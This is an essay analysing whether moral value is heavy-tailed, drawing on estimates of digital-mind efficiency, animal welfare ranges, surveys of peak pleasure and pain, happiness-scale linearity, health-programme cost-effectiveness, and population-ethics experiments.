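Computers that ran colder or avoided erasing information could do better. Bostrom mentions an extreme case in which a civilisation stores all the mass and energy it can reach until the universe has cooled to 10^-29 kelvin. It could then perform up to 10^121 irreversible operations, enough for about 3 × 10^96 years of emulated life. That is over 10^62 times his biological estimate, so 10^20 isn't a physical limit either. Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* derives limits on the speed and memory of computers, but warns that nobody may ever reach them.

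John's claim is about matter, so an estimate from a 1999 mailing-list exchange, *Re: Volume of Human-Equivalent Intelligence*, fits it better. In that estimate, a computer equivalent to a human brain might occupy 10^4 to 10^5 cubic microns, which is 10 billion to 100 billion times smaller than a brain, at about 10^15. Bostrom replied that the estimate could easily be wrong by a couple of orders of magnitude, and asked whether it allowed for cooling. Cooling matters because a computer of 10^5 cubic microns using 20 watts would have to shed about 25 times as much heat per square metre as the surface of the Sun.

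### Differences between digital minds

Even if computers are 10^20 times as efficient as biology at supporting every kind of mind, a civilisation that gave three quarters of its resources to computers, and the rest to farms and nature reserves, would capture three quarters of the possible value, provided all its computers were equally valuable. John, commenting as tylermjohn, guesses that about 75 per cent of everything will be computers anyway because they are so useful, so converting the rest would improve the world by only a third. He is more worried that most of the computers will do unconscious work, such as solving scientific problems or accumulating power.

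An advantage that all digital minds share doesn't affect how they compare with one another. So for John's hypothesis to hold in a civilisation made mostly of computers, some computations must be far more valuable than others that use the same hardware.

Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways in which digital minds could gain far more welfare than humans from the same resources, but several of these apply to any digital mind. For instance, software is easy to copy, and virtual goods cost less than houses and transport. In one of their examples, the energy that keeps a human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life whether those minds are happy or miserable.

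Fast digital minds aren't much more efficient sources of value than slow ones. Computer clocks already tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind might live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. But doubling its speed takes about twice as much hardware, and more than twice near the limits of the technology. The same hardware could instead run two minds at the original speed.

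*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* distinguishes being numerous from being individually better at turning resources into welfare. The distinction hardly matters on the total view, because a thousand minds that each need few resources can add as much value as one mind with a thousand times the welfare. But it matters a great deal on the average view, because further copies of an average mind add nothing.

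The other advantages on the list depend on the mind's design: how much pleasure it can feel, how easily it can satisfy its preferences and how large it is. These could make some digital minds far more valuable than others. John roughly estimates that removing everything in a human brain that pleasure doesn't require, and keeping the pleasure centres active, would increase total pleasure by at least a few orders of magnitude. For example, if pleasure requires a thousandth of the brain and people feel it a tenth of the time, the gain is a factor of 10,000.

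Shulman and Bostrom provide some support for this. Much of the cortex processes detailed visual information, yet blind people seem to be just as conscious as people with perfect sight. They also note that many theories of consciousness, when made precise enough to apply to computers, seem to imply that extremely simple systems are conscious. If one of those theories is right, engineers could remove far more than 99.9 per cent of the brain. But even if a single neuron's worth of computation could produce pleasure as intense as a whole brain's, the gain would be a factor of 86 billion, or about 10^11. Reaching 10^20 would require much more intense pleasure as well.

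A less extreme number would still worry a classical hedonist. With a 10,000-fold gain, a universe full of ordinary emulated humans would capture at most a ten-thousandth of the possible value. But that estimate depends on guesses about how the brain produces pleasure, and the physics of computation doesn't support those guesses.

### Dividing 86 billion neurons

The size of a mind might matter as much as what it computes. In John's example, the neurons in one human brain could instead supply 430 rats or about 285 million nematodes, which have 302 neurons each. He says intuitions differ about which option is best, but that one is probably vastly more valuable than the others.

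The table gives the total value of each option, with the human brain set at 1, if a mind's value is again proportional to its neuron count raised to some power.

| Power | One human | 430 rats | 285 million nematodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 21 | 17,000 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.8 | 7 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.000000004 |

John is right about the gap if the power is 0.5 or 2, but if it is between 0.9 and 1.1, the best option is at most about seven times as good as the worst. A gap of 10^20 between the human and the worms would require a power of about 3.4. The rats are never the best option, because with any single power other than 1, the best minds are either the smallest or the largest available.

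Shulman and Bostrom observe that human-sized minds would be best only if there were a threshold near that size, or a change there in how fast value grows. For example, suppose a mind needs a minimum number of neurons to have any welfare, and its value is the square root of the number of neurons above that minimum. The mind with the most value per neuron then has exactly twice the minimum. Human brains are the ideal size if the minimum is 43 billion neurons. If the minimum is one million, the ideal mind has two million neurons and produces about 150 times as much value per neuron as a human brain.

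Shulman and Bostrom consider such a coincidence somewhat unlikely from an impartial point of view, but less surprising if welfare is defined in terms of human experience or human nature. Neither their argument nor John's version of it establishes how large the gap is.

### Animals' capacity for welfare

Comparisons between animals could help show how welfare depends on brain size. Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates* compares 11 farmed species with humans. An animal's welfare range is the difference between the best and worst states it can be in at a given time. The table gives the estimates for five of the species, with the human range set at 1.

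| Species | Median | Range from 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 |

The researchers began with theories about what pleasure and pain are for, such as helping animals learn or compare options. They then searched the scientific literature for over 90 traits that might indicate how intense an animal's experiences can be, and combined the results of several models. They adjusted the estimates for the chance that some animals have more experience per second than humans and the chance that an animal feels nothing. The technical annex, *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, gives an average probability of sentience of about 93 per cent for pigs and 47 per cent for bees.

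The median for humans is about 500 times the median for silkworms, a small difference compared with the numbers in John's argument. But if brains of very different sizes have similar capacities for welfare, their capacities per neuron must be very different. A honeybee has about a million neurons, so a welfare range of 0.071 would give it about 6,000 times as much capacity for welfare per neuron as a human. In the model used above, this corresponds to a power of about 0.2. If the same power held for even smaller brains, 285 million nematodes would have several million times the capacity for welfare of one human.

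This is weak evidence for such a low power, because the method tends to produce small gaps between individuals. The researchers recorded most traits as present or absent, though they accept that many come in degrees. An animal with a tenth of the traits is therefore unlikely to be assigned a millionth of the human range, even if its experiences are a million times less intense. Rethink Priorities replies that there is no agreed objective measure of intensity, and that it shouldn't posit differences without evidence. It is also sceptical of using neuron counts as the only guide, and calls its estimates placeholders.

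The estimates also assume hedonism and give equal weight to equal amounts of welfare, regardless of species. Rethink Priorities thinks rejecting hedonism might lower the animals' figures by about two thirds, but not much more. A species with a wide welfare range can have very bad experiences as well as very good ones, so it could still be a very poor source of value if its members usually suffer.

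### How large a mind can usefully be

If value grows faster than the number of neurons, the best minds are larger than human brains, so it matters how large a mind can become and still work as a single mind. Signal delays, the basis of Moorhouse's objection above, set a limit that depends on how fast the mind runs.

A nerve signal travelling at 10 metres per second takes about 15 milliseconds to cross a human brain. Light travels 4,500 kilometres in that time. A mind that thought at human speed could therefore be wider than the Moon without its signals taking longer to cross it than ours do. Light would take nearly half a second to cross a mind as wide as Jupiter, which is slow but perhaps tolerable.

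If a signal took half a second to cross a mind that ran a million times faster than a human's, the mind would experience that delay as more than five days. Its distant parts would be more like people exchanging letters than like the two halves of a brain. To keep its delays in proportion to ours, it could be only about 4.5 metres wide. Larger minds are also harder to cool, because the heat they produce increases with their volume, while the surface through which they lose it increases more slowly.

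These limits still allow very large differences in value. A sphere 4.5 metres wide has the volume of about 37,000 human brains. If it were as densely packed with neurons as a brain, and value grew with the square of the number of neurons, it would produce 37,000 times as much value per neuron as a human brain. If value grew with the power of 1.1 instead, it would produce only about three times as much. So signal delays weaken John's argument mainly by ruling out the most extreme cases, such as a fast mind the size of a star.

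### Pleasure and pain per joule

A hedonist estimating how good or bad the future could be would also need to compare the best minds with the worst. Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, contrasts hedonium with "dolorium", matter arranged to produce as much pain as possible. If a civilisation made a significant amount of either, ordinary human and animal lives would be negligible in the hedonist's total. Shulman thinks even computers built for other purposes would probably matter orders of magnitude less than hedonium or dolorium. The value of the future would then be roughly the energy spent on hedonium times its pleasure per joule, minus the energy spent on dolorium times its pain per joule.

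Shulman assumes by default that the two rates are equal. Whatever pleasure requires, such as links to memory and decision-making, pain seems to require too. Evolution may have given animals pains more intense than their pleasures, but designers maximising either wouldn't have to copy that imbalance. If he is right, a hedonist would count a future with slightly more hedonium than dolorium as good on balance.

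One reader, Gwern, objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, and that pain is much easier to induce in people than pleasure. Shulman replied that these facts reflect evolutionary pressures. Injuries are easy to detect at a particular place in the body, while most good things are harder to identify, so it is useful for certain nerves to connect directly to pain. Artificial minds wouldn't need the same connections. This answers the objection about pain in animals and so removes a reason to expect an asymmetry, but it isn't evidence that the two rates are equal.

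Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* describes views on which pleasure has an upper limit, such as that of some Epicureans, who held that pleasure reaches its limit when pain is completely absent. On such a view, a perfectly content person is already as well off as anyone can be at that moment. Hedonium could still support more contented minds per joule, but their pleasure would be no more intense than that person's.

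Knutsson (2017) doubts that Shulman's question has a clear meaning. He compares it to asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, which no one could answer without defining a unit of each and a way to compare them. He adds that even if pleasure and pain had equal output per joule, pain could be easier to produce, since its hardware might be easier to design. The two could also differ in intensity, because a machine could reach the largest total through many mild experiences.

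One common proposal defines a unit of pleasure as the smallest difference a subject can notice. Knutsson objects that a machine built to produce as many of these differences as possible might not seem to feel more pleasure, in the morally relevant sense, than a human who experiences fewer. Engineers might someday measure how many operations such a machine performs per joule, but they would need a theory of pleasure to say how much welfare those operations produce, and a theory of value to say how much that welfare is worth.

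## Measured distributions of experience and of cost-effectiveness

Researchers can ask people how much their own experiences differ in intensity, though nobody can yet measure how much pleasure an engineered mind would feel. If the best moments of a human life are hundreds of times as intense as ordinary ones, pleasure has a heavy tail even among existing brains. Moorhouse and MacAskill rely partly on this kind of evidence, citing a survey in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. They also mention that health programmes differ greatly in how much good they do per dollar.

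### A survey of best and worst experiences

The survey comes from the Qualia Research Institute, a San Francisco group that studies consciousness. *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain* (Gómez-Emilsson 2019) first reported the results, and *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (Gómez-Emilsson and Percy 2023) analysed them in more detail. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is. The hypothesis is that the most intense pleasures and pains humans can have are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest, and common enough to matter. This is mainly a claim about range rather than tails. If intensities were spread evenly between 1 and 1,000, the range would be a thousandfold, but the average intensity would still be about half the maximum.

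Gómez-Emilsson recruited respondents in 2019 through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, and paid each of them $1.75. He discarded 13 of the 110 responses because they seemed to come from bots. The remaining 97 respondents had an average age of 36.5, and about half were women. The survey required "Masters" status, which Mechanical Turk workers earn through a good record of completed tasks, according to the 2019 report. This status implies nothing about education, but the 2023 paper calls it a "master's qualification" and describes the respondents as highly educated because of it.

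Respondents named their three most pleasurable and three most painful experiences and rated each on a slider from 0 to 10. They then wrote how many times worse the most painful experience was than the second most painful, and answered a similar question about pleasure. The median answer was 2 for both. Among the 77 people who gave clear answers, at least three quarters put the ratio at 1.5 or more. In the 2019 analysis, a quarter of respondents said their worst experience was at least four times as bad as their second worst.

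Gómez-Emilsson and Percy argue that if the top step is a doubling, about six steps of that size would cover a hundredfold range. However, the answers don't show that the lower steps are as large as the top one, and in a heavy-tailed distribution they usually aren't. Under a power law with an exponent of 1, the best experience is typically twice as intense as the second, the second about 1.4 times as intense as the third, and the third about 1.26 times as intense as the fourth. Six steps down from the top typically reduce the intensity by a factor of about 12, whereas six halvings would reduce it by a factor of 64.

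### What a ratio of two implies

The ratio between the top two values still helps distinguish heavy tails from light ones, because they predict very different ratios. If intensities follow a power law with tail exponent α, the chance that the top value is at least r times the second is r^(−α), however many experiences a person has had. A median ratio of 2 therefore implies an α of about 1. A quarter of people should then report a ratio of at least 4, which matches the 2019 figure for pain.

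The exponential distribution is a standard example of a light tail. The average gap between its two largest values is the same however large the second-largest is, while the second-largest value grows as people have more experiences. For n independent experiences, the chance that the largest value is at least double the second-largest is 2/(n + 1).

| Distribution of intensities | Top at least twice the second | Top at least four times the second |
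|---|---|---|
| Survey answers about pain | 50% or more | 25% |
| Power law, α = 1 | 50% | 25% |
| Exponential, 3 experiences | 50% | 20% |
| Exponential, 10 experiences | 18% | 1.4% |
| Exponential, 100 experiences | 2% | 0.002% |
| Exponential, 1,000 experiences | 0.2% | under 0.00001% |

If people compare hundreds of separate experiences and report the ratios accurately, their answers are almost impossible to reconcile with an exponential distribution. But if they think of only three major events, an exponential distribution fits nearly as well as the power law. The true number is hard to determine. A 45-year-old has lived about 17,000 days, but may have had only a few dozen experiences that could plausibly count as the worst, and many of those are related, such as the months of grief after one death. With 30 independent experiences, an exponential distribution would give a ratio of 2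 or more about 6 per cent of the time. Taken at face value, the answers therefore favour a heavy tail, but less strongly than a calculation with 1,000 experiences suggests.

The paper's own test is less informative. It compared the survey with simulations of people whose experiences follow either a bell curve or a log-normal distribution, and the log-normal simulation resembled the survey more closely. But the test first rescaled each set of ratios to run from 0 to 1, which removes the size of the ratios and leaves only the shape of their distribution. The log-normal distribution has a standard deviation of 1. If that refers to the natural logarithm, as is usual, the typical ratio between the top two of 1,000 experiences would be about 1.2, well below the 2 that respondents reported.

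The paper notes that a wider log-normal distribution would produce larger ratios. A typical ratio of 2 with 1,000 experiences would require a standard deviation of about 3.3, and the best experience would then typically be about 40,000 times as intense as the median. Under a power law with an exponent of 1, it would be only about 700 times as intense. The survey answers are compatible with both distributions, so they provide little evidence about the size of the whole range.

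Even the smaller figure would matter to a hedonist. In the earlier model with a thousand kinds of state, an exponent of 1 implies that someone whose life consisted of 1,000 equally long experiences would have over a hundred times as much pleasure if they always felt as good as at their best moment. That is a large loss for ordinary life, but far smaller than a factor of 10^20.

### What respondents may have been reporting

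All of this assumes that people can report ratios of feeling, which is doubtful. Someone who remembers one pain as much worse than another, when asked how many times worse, will naturally answer "twice". Two is the smallest whole number above one, and it was the median ratio for both pleasure and pain. Under a power law with an exponent of 1, a third of people should report ratios below 1.5, but at most a quarter of the clear answers did. We would expect this if people rounded small differences up, though the sample is too small to be strong evidence. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that a future survey include examples of small ratios, so that people feel comfortable giving them. They also propose questions to identify people who exaggerate or struggle with numbers.

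Respondents may also have compared something other than intensity. The survey didn't specify a length of time or distinguish physical from emotional pain. The most common pleasures were falling in love, with 42 mentions, and the birth of children, with 41, while the most common pains were the death of a father and childbirth. Falling in love can last for months, so a person who calls it twice as good as a holiday may mean it brought twice as much happiness in total. A parent may rank the birth of a child first because of what it meant, even if other moments felt more intense. On average, people rated their mother's death at 9.4 out of 10 and migraines at 5.4, but this is weak evidence that grief hurts more per second than a migraine.

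Memory introduces another bias. If people remember each pain with some random error, the one they remember as the worst is likely to be one they exaggerate, so the gap between it and the next worst can look larger than it was. Diaries would reduce this bias, but people might have to keep them for years because extreme experiences are so rare.

Respondents' ratings also conflict with their ratios. Most put their top experiences between 8 and 10 on the slider. If they used it in proportion to intensity, a person who rated two pains at 10 and 8 should call the first 1.25 times as bad. In fact, 86 per cent gave a larger ratio for pain than their ratings implied, and 88 per cent did so for pleasure. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy infer that people squeeze a wide range of intense experiences into the top of the scale, and they call this compression a "kink". The ratings could equally be roughly right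 and the ratios exaggerated. The survey cannot distinguish these explanations, because both measures come from the same people's memories.

### Pain scales and noticeable differences

Some people who design pain scales claim that moving up the scale multiplies the intensity of pain. The entomologist Justin Schmidt let over 80 species of insects sting him and rated their stings from 1 to 4. He said that ten honeybee stings equal one harvester ant sting, and ten harvester ant stings equal one bullet ant sting. If each point on his scale multiplies pain by ten, as this suggests, a sting rated 4 is 1,000 times as painful as one rated 1. Cluster Busters, a group for people with cluster headaches, describes a 10 on its scale as ten times as intense as a 5, rather than twice. If each point on that scale multiplies intensity equally, a 10 is only about 63 times as intense as a 1.

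These claims come from people with unusually wide experience of pain, which Mechanical Turk workers mostly lack. But Schmidt said only that he "kind of" tells people his factor of ten, and he didn't derive it from any measurement. Gómez-Emilsson also asked people who had taken a strong dose of the psychedelic 5-MeO-DMT how intense it was, and they usually said it was at least 100 times as intense as normal consciousness. He acknowledges many reasons to be sceptical of this figure. It also concerns the intensity of consciousness in general, which might not be proportional to pleasure.

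Another idea is to count just-noticeable differences, the smallest changes that a person can detect. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy imagine increasing someone's pain gradually from zero and adding one point whenever the person notices a change. This treats every noticeable change as equally large, but Gómez-Emilsson (2022), in *Review of Log Scales*, suggests that each one might multiply the feeling by a constant. If a person notices 100 changes, the range is 100 under the first assumption and about 14,000 under the second if each change adds 10 per cent. The number of noticeable changes is the same in both cases, so counting them can't determine which assumption is right.

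Evidence from biology is also indirect. Researchers have found that cascades of activity in the brains of macaque monkeys follow a power law. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy cite this as support for their view, but nobody has shown that pleasure is proportional to the size of such a cascade. They also consider the objection that intense feelings presumably use energy, so evolution should have made them only as strong as they need to be to motivate us. They reply that many separate factors contribute to how good or bad we feel and rarely all occur together, so the brain may need a capacity for feeling far beyond its everyday use.

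### Whether happiness scales are linear

A larger body of research examines the ordinary scales on which people report happiness or life satisfaction. A scale is linear if each step represents the same change in feeling, so that going from 4 to 5 is as large an improvement as going from 8 to 9. In *Can we trust wellbeing surveys*, Samuelsson, Dupret and colleagues (2023) ran a pilot with 128 people for the Happier Lives Institute and found tentative evidence that people use these scales roughly linearly, although only 56 per cent of participants said that they did.

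*A Happy Probability* (2024) argues that people might treat the steps on the scale as equal because they want to convey their feelings accurately. It reviews the evidence and concludes that any departures are too small to change many practical conclusions. Behaviour provides some support. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy cite a finding by the economists Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald that people's likelihood of trying something new in a part of their life rises roughly linearly with their reported dissatisfaction with it. But this would show that the scale is linear only if the chance of acting also rises in proportion to the underlying feeling, which nobody has established.

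Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, found in an experiment that people departed only mildly from linear use of response scales, in which each step marks an equal difference. They then checked how much such departures would affect the results of over 80 published economics papers. About a fifth of the results could change direction, such as from a benefit to a harm. The relative size of effects was much less reliable, and the estimated income needed to make up for unemployment, for example, could vary by a factor of ten. Claims about concentration are claims about relative size, and a scale that can show one experience is better than another may not show whether it is twice or twenty times as good.

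Even if the scale is perfectly linear between 2 and 8, the top of it remains uncertain. Most participants in the Happier Lives Institute's pilot said they took the ends of the scale to be the most extreme levels possible, either for any human or for themselves. If they meant this literally and used the whole scale linearly, a person at 7.5 is three quarters of the way to the best possible state, which is incompatible with a very heavy tail. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy think the gap between 8 and 10 may span at least another order of magnitude. If a 10 is ten times as good as an 8, and the scale is linear up to 8, a person at 7.5 has only about 9 per cent of the maximum.

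People could use the scale linearly for everyday life and still compress it at the top, since they may never have felt anything close to the maximum and so can't know how far away it is. The evidence for linearity therefore neither supports nor rules out a heavy tail in pleasure. That evidence also mostly concerns satisfaction with life, which is a judgement about how one's life is going and may have a natural ceiling even if pleasure doesn't.

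### Trading time for intensity

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy propose a survey that asks people for a choice instead of a ratio. It asks how many fairly pleasant days they would exchange for bland ones to get one more day as good as their best. Suppose a pleasant day is 6 out of 10, a bland one is 2.5, and a best-ever day is 9.5. Making one pleasant day bland loses 3.5 points, and turning another into a best-ever day gains 3.5. So people who use the scale linearly and care only about total pleasure should give up at most one pleasant day. If people would give up a hundred, the best day must be worth at least 350 points more than a pleasant one, which is far beyond the end of the scale.

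Health economists already use similar questions to compare illnesses, but the answers would still be hard to interpret. A person might accept a hundred bland days in exchange for another day like their wedding because they would treasure the memory for decades, or might refuse because they dislike boredom. These choices measure how much people want an experience, for whatever reason. They would measure its intensity only if nothing else about the experience mattered to them.

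The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote in his autobiography that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. The novelist Fyodor Dostoevsky, who had epilepsy, described a happiness before his seizures so great that a few seconds of it would be worth ten years of life. If "a few" means five, each second of bliss would be worth over 60 million seconds of ordinary life.

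Moorhouse and MacAskill quote both passages but think they are probably hyperbole, and doubt that either man would really have chosen to die ten years earlier for another such experience. The source of the second passage is also unclear. Moorhouse and MacAskill present it as Dostoevsky's account of his own seizures, but Gómez-Emilsson attributes a nearly identical sentence to Prince Myshkin, the epileptic hero of *The Idiot*, and a more modest description of harmony and unimaginable happiness to one of Dostoevsky's letters. Myshkin probably speaks from Dostoevsky's experience, but a character in a novel has even less reason to be exact about numbers. The passages are good evidence that some people have had experiences far better than anything in their everyday lives, but poor evidence of how many times better those experiences were.

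### The cost-effectiveness of health programmes

Gómez-Emilsson compares the distribution of pain to that of charities, where choosing one from the top 1 per cent rather than at random can do orders of magnitude more good. Data on health programmes, unlike reports of bliss, don't depend on people's memories. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite the philosopher Toby Ord's 2013 essay *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health*, which compares estimates of how many years of healthy life 108 health interventions in developing countries gained per $1,000. The estimates ranged from 0.02 to 300, with a median of 5. The best intervention was 60 times as cost-effective as the median and 15,000 times as cost-effective as the worst.

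Some of this variation must be error, because the true effect of a health programme is hard to estimate. The programmes with the highest estimates are the most likely to be overestimated, and the larger the errors are, the more those estimates need to be reduced. Suppose that true effectiveness and the errors are both log-normal, and that errors account for half the variance in the logarithms of the estimates. A programme with an estimate 100 times the median is then typically only about 10 times as effective as the median. If errors account for a tenth of the variance, it is typically about 63 times as effective. So the distribution can still have a heavy tail after the correction, but the most extreme estimates shrink the most. The same applies to the studies of education and climate policy mentioned earlier, which look for power laws in estimates that also contain errors.

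A more basic problem is that these differences reflect how much it costs to produce a good, not how much the good is worth. The value of a health programme per dollar is the number of healthy years it produces per dollar, multiplied by the value of a healthy year. Ord's measure counts every healthy year equally, so all the variation comes from the number of years produced per dollar. If preventing a death with an operation costs 10,000 times as much as preventing one with a vaccine, the vaccine is 10,000 times as cost-effective, although the two results are equally valuable.

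John's hypothesis depends on large differences in how much moral value different ends produce from the same resources. An advanced civilisation would probably find efficient ways to produce whatever it wanted, so differences between good and bad methods would tend to disappear, but differences between ends would remain. Comparing two ways of preventing malaria measures a difference between methods, so it can't be used to estimate how much better hedonium would be than a society of friends.

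However, the health data weaken the hope that people will do well as long as they want the right things. Nearly everyone agrees that a year of healthy life is good, yet governments and charities still fund programmes that produce far fewer healthy years than others would for the same money. This is partly due to ignorance, which better research could correct. Other aims, such as helping one's own country or a particular group of patients, probably also contribute, and these could persist however much people learned.

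### Today's people and today's options

For John, a heavy tail in experience matters only if people also don't want the best experiences very much. The survey gives mixed evidence on this. Love, children, marriage and sex were the most common answers about pleasure, and people want these intensely and spend much of their lives pursuing them. If they contain most of the best experiences, people already want roughly the right things. But common experiences are more likely to be named in such a survey because more people have had them. Four of the 97 respondents named the drug MDMA. Gómez-Emilsson estimates that about 12 per cent of people like them have taken it, which would be around 12 respondents, so perhaps a third of those who had tried it ranked it among their three best experiences. The sample is tiny, but the result fits John's picture of a very good state that few people seek.

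New options can be far better than anything in an earlier sample, and the sample gives little indication of how much better. A similar survey of experiences in 1900 could not have included MDMA, which had not yet been made, and a list of health measures from 1790 would have omitted vaccination. The survey of experiences covers only what a few dozen people have felt, so it doesn't show how much better minds unlike ours could feel. If its ratios are accurate, they give a lower bound on the range of possible pleasure. For health programmes, the spread could even narrow as governments fund the best measures and abandon the worst.

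## What people want now, from surveys, spending and the treatment of animals

John's hypothesis depends on certain desires, which researchers can study fairly directly by asking people what they want or looking at what they buy, at least for the options people have today.

### Animals as a test of the hypothesis today

John thinks whether his hypothesis already holds depends largely on how much animals matter. If they don't matter at all, he thinks what people want matches moral value fairly well. People want some things that have little value in themselves (his example is Notre Dame) and care too little about outsiders, but they give most of their moral concern to human welfare, which would then account for nearly all moral value.

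Human wants together cover human welfare, though unevenly, because nearly everyone wants to live well and has some money, labour or influence to use for that purpose. This doesn't require people to care about strangers. Animals, however, have nothing to bargain with. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, similarly points out that oppressed groups of people won better treatment partly by protesting, striking and persuading others, which chickens can't do.

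John supposes that, if animals matter a great deal, they may account for about 99.99999 per cent of all value, which leaves one part in ten million for humans. A few lines later he uses 99.9999 per cent, which leaves one part in a million. He doesn't derive either figure from a count, and there are too few farmed land animals to support either figure on their own. Forethought estimates that factory farms slaughter over 70 billion land animals a year by 2025, including about 200 million chickens a day. If these animals live for two months on average, about 12 billion are alive at any time, compared with about 8 billion people. Even if each animal counted as much as a person, humans would account for 40 per cent of the total.

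John's figures therefore depend on other animals, especially insects. The table uses a common order-of-magnitude guess of 10^19 living insects and gives each animal a weight relative to one human. A weight of 0.33 is close to Rethink Priorities' median estimate of a chicken's capacity for welfare.

| Weight of a farmed animal | Weight of an insect | Humans' share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 98.5% |
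| 0.33 | 0 | 67% |
| 0.33 | 10^-9 | 36% |
| 0.33 | 10^-6 | 0.08% |
| 0.33 | 10^-3 | 0.00008% |

The last row is close to John's one part in a million. Using Rethink Priorities' median for silkworms, 0.002, would make the human share slightly smaller. But its range extends down to zero, so a careful person could accept any of these rows.

These are shares of all the welfare at stake, good or bad, and they don't show how much people could achieve by caring more. Nobody knows how to improve the lives of 10^19 insects, so a society that ignores them may waste little of the value it could produce today. Farmed animals are a better test because people breed them and decide how they live. Forethought notes that people in rich countries would lose very little by not buying chicken. If chickens feel pain and fear, people are accepting a large harm for a small benefit. Anyone who gives chickens substantial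 weight has good evidence that what people want can be very different from what is morally valuable. But neglect of one group of animals doesn't show that value follows a power law.

John finds the direction of history encouraging so far, because people care more about outsiders, including animals, than they once did. But factory farming did not exist in 1900, and Forethought points out that meat consumption has since risen vastly while the conditions of farmed animals have worsened. Sympathy for animals may have grown even as new technology made it cheaper to harm them.

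The same could happen with digital minds. Forethought warns that designers could build them never to complain, and even to enjoy a kind of servitude that might still be bad for them. Like chickens, they would then be unable to protest. People who tell a pollster that digital minds deserve good treatment might still use the cheapest ones, as many people who dislike cruelty to animals buy factory-farmed meat.

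### How much of a good thing people want

Hedonists can hope that even people who care little about others' pleasure want as much as possible for themselves. In *How much is enough in a perfect world*, Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018) tested whether people want as much as possible of anything good when nothing prevents them from having it. In their first study, they asked 2,392 people in nine countries and regions, including China, India, Chile and the United States, to choose their ideal levels of several goods. For health, freedom, happiness, pleasure and self-esteem, participants' ideals were mostly around 70 to 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Around the World, People Have Surprisingly Modest Notions of the Ideal Life*.

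Their other answers were also modest. On average they wanted to live to 90. When they imagined a pill that guaranteed eternal youth, the median rose only to 120. The median ideal IQ was about 130, which is high but well short of genius. A second study in 27 countries produced similar results. The researchers classed some cultures as holistic, meaning that they emphasise contradiction, change and context. People in those cultures chose lower levels for themselves than people elsewhere, but the cultures didn't differ in their ideals for society.

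If people mean these answers literally, they don't want the greatest possible pleasure even for themselves. By settling for 75 out of 100, they would lose a quarter of that pleasure if the scale is linear, and over nine tenths if the top of the scale is as compressed as Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suspect.

People may not have meant their answers literally, however. Some avoid the ends of any scale, and "maximum pleasure" may suggest someone who feels pleasure even at a funeral. Hornsey interprets the answers as showing that people want good things without excluding darker experiences. An average of 75 can also include a minority who chose 100, and even a minority is enough to give a state some width on John's plot.

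### Choosing a pleasant illusion

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, used a thought experiment to explore whether people want anything besides good experiences. He imagined scientists who could give you any experiences you desired, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, and he asked whether you should plug in for life. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 84 per cent of participants in a 2014 study by Dan Weijers were against plugging in, as were 71 per cent in a 2018 study by Hindriks and Douven, who used a shorter version of the scenario.

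Philosophers usually discuss these answers as evidence against hedonism. Even if hedonism is true, the answers suggest that most people don't want what it recommends.

Critics reply that people may simply be attached to the life they know. In 2010, Felipe De Brigard reversed the story by asking students to imagine that their lives so far had been simulated and that they could now unplug. In some versions their real life was in a maximum-security prison, in others they were a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, and in others he told them nothing about it. He concluded that reality appeals less to people when choosing it means giving up what they are used to. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard 2025) adds that people may also refuse the machine because they dislike risk. Weijers objected that attachment to the status quo also biases responses to alternative stories like these. In De Brigard's,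 for instance, it favours staying in the machine.

Weijers tried to remove the bias in both directions. He changed Nozick's story in three steps, each of which reduced the share of people who preferred reality.

| Version of the story | Share who preferred reality |
|---|---|
| Nozick's original | 84% |
| With fewer irrelevant details | 68% |
| Choosing for a stranger | 56% |
| Choosing for a stranger, with neither life as the status quo | 44% |

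By the last version, a small majority favoured the experience machine. *The experience machine and the expertise defense* describes people who would refuse to enter the machine themselves but would advise a stranger to enter it permanently. It also reports evidence that professional philosophers are also susceptible to such biases.

The choice for a stranger is more relevant, since anyone who makes hedonium is making it for other minds. It suggests that people want pleasure for others more than Nozick's version implies. But the machine's users experience friendship and achievement, which the most efficient hedonium would leave out, so someone could choose the machine for a stranger and still see no point in filling a galaxy with minds that feel only bliss.

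### Larger and happier populations

On linear views, most of the value humanity could create depends on how many good lives there are, so it matters whether people want more of them. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments on this and related questions, with 5,776 people recruited online in the United States.

Participants thought creating happy people was good. They rated changes to a world on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant the change made no difference. The average rating for adding one extremely happy person was 5.64 if the world was empty and 4.74 if it already held ten billion people whose lives were neutral.

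But they soon stopped wanting more happy people. In another experiment, participants compared two civilisations that would last for millions of years, one with ten times as many people as the other. Everyone in both was equally happy, and the researchers said there would be several Earth-like planets and no shortages or overpopulation. Participants preferred 10,000 people to 1,000 and slightly preferred ten million to one million, but they slightly preferred one billion to ten billion. When the researchers asked for the ideal size, the median answer was 1.5 million, less than a five-thousandth of the world's present population.

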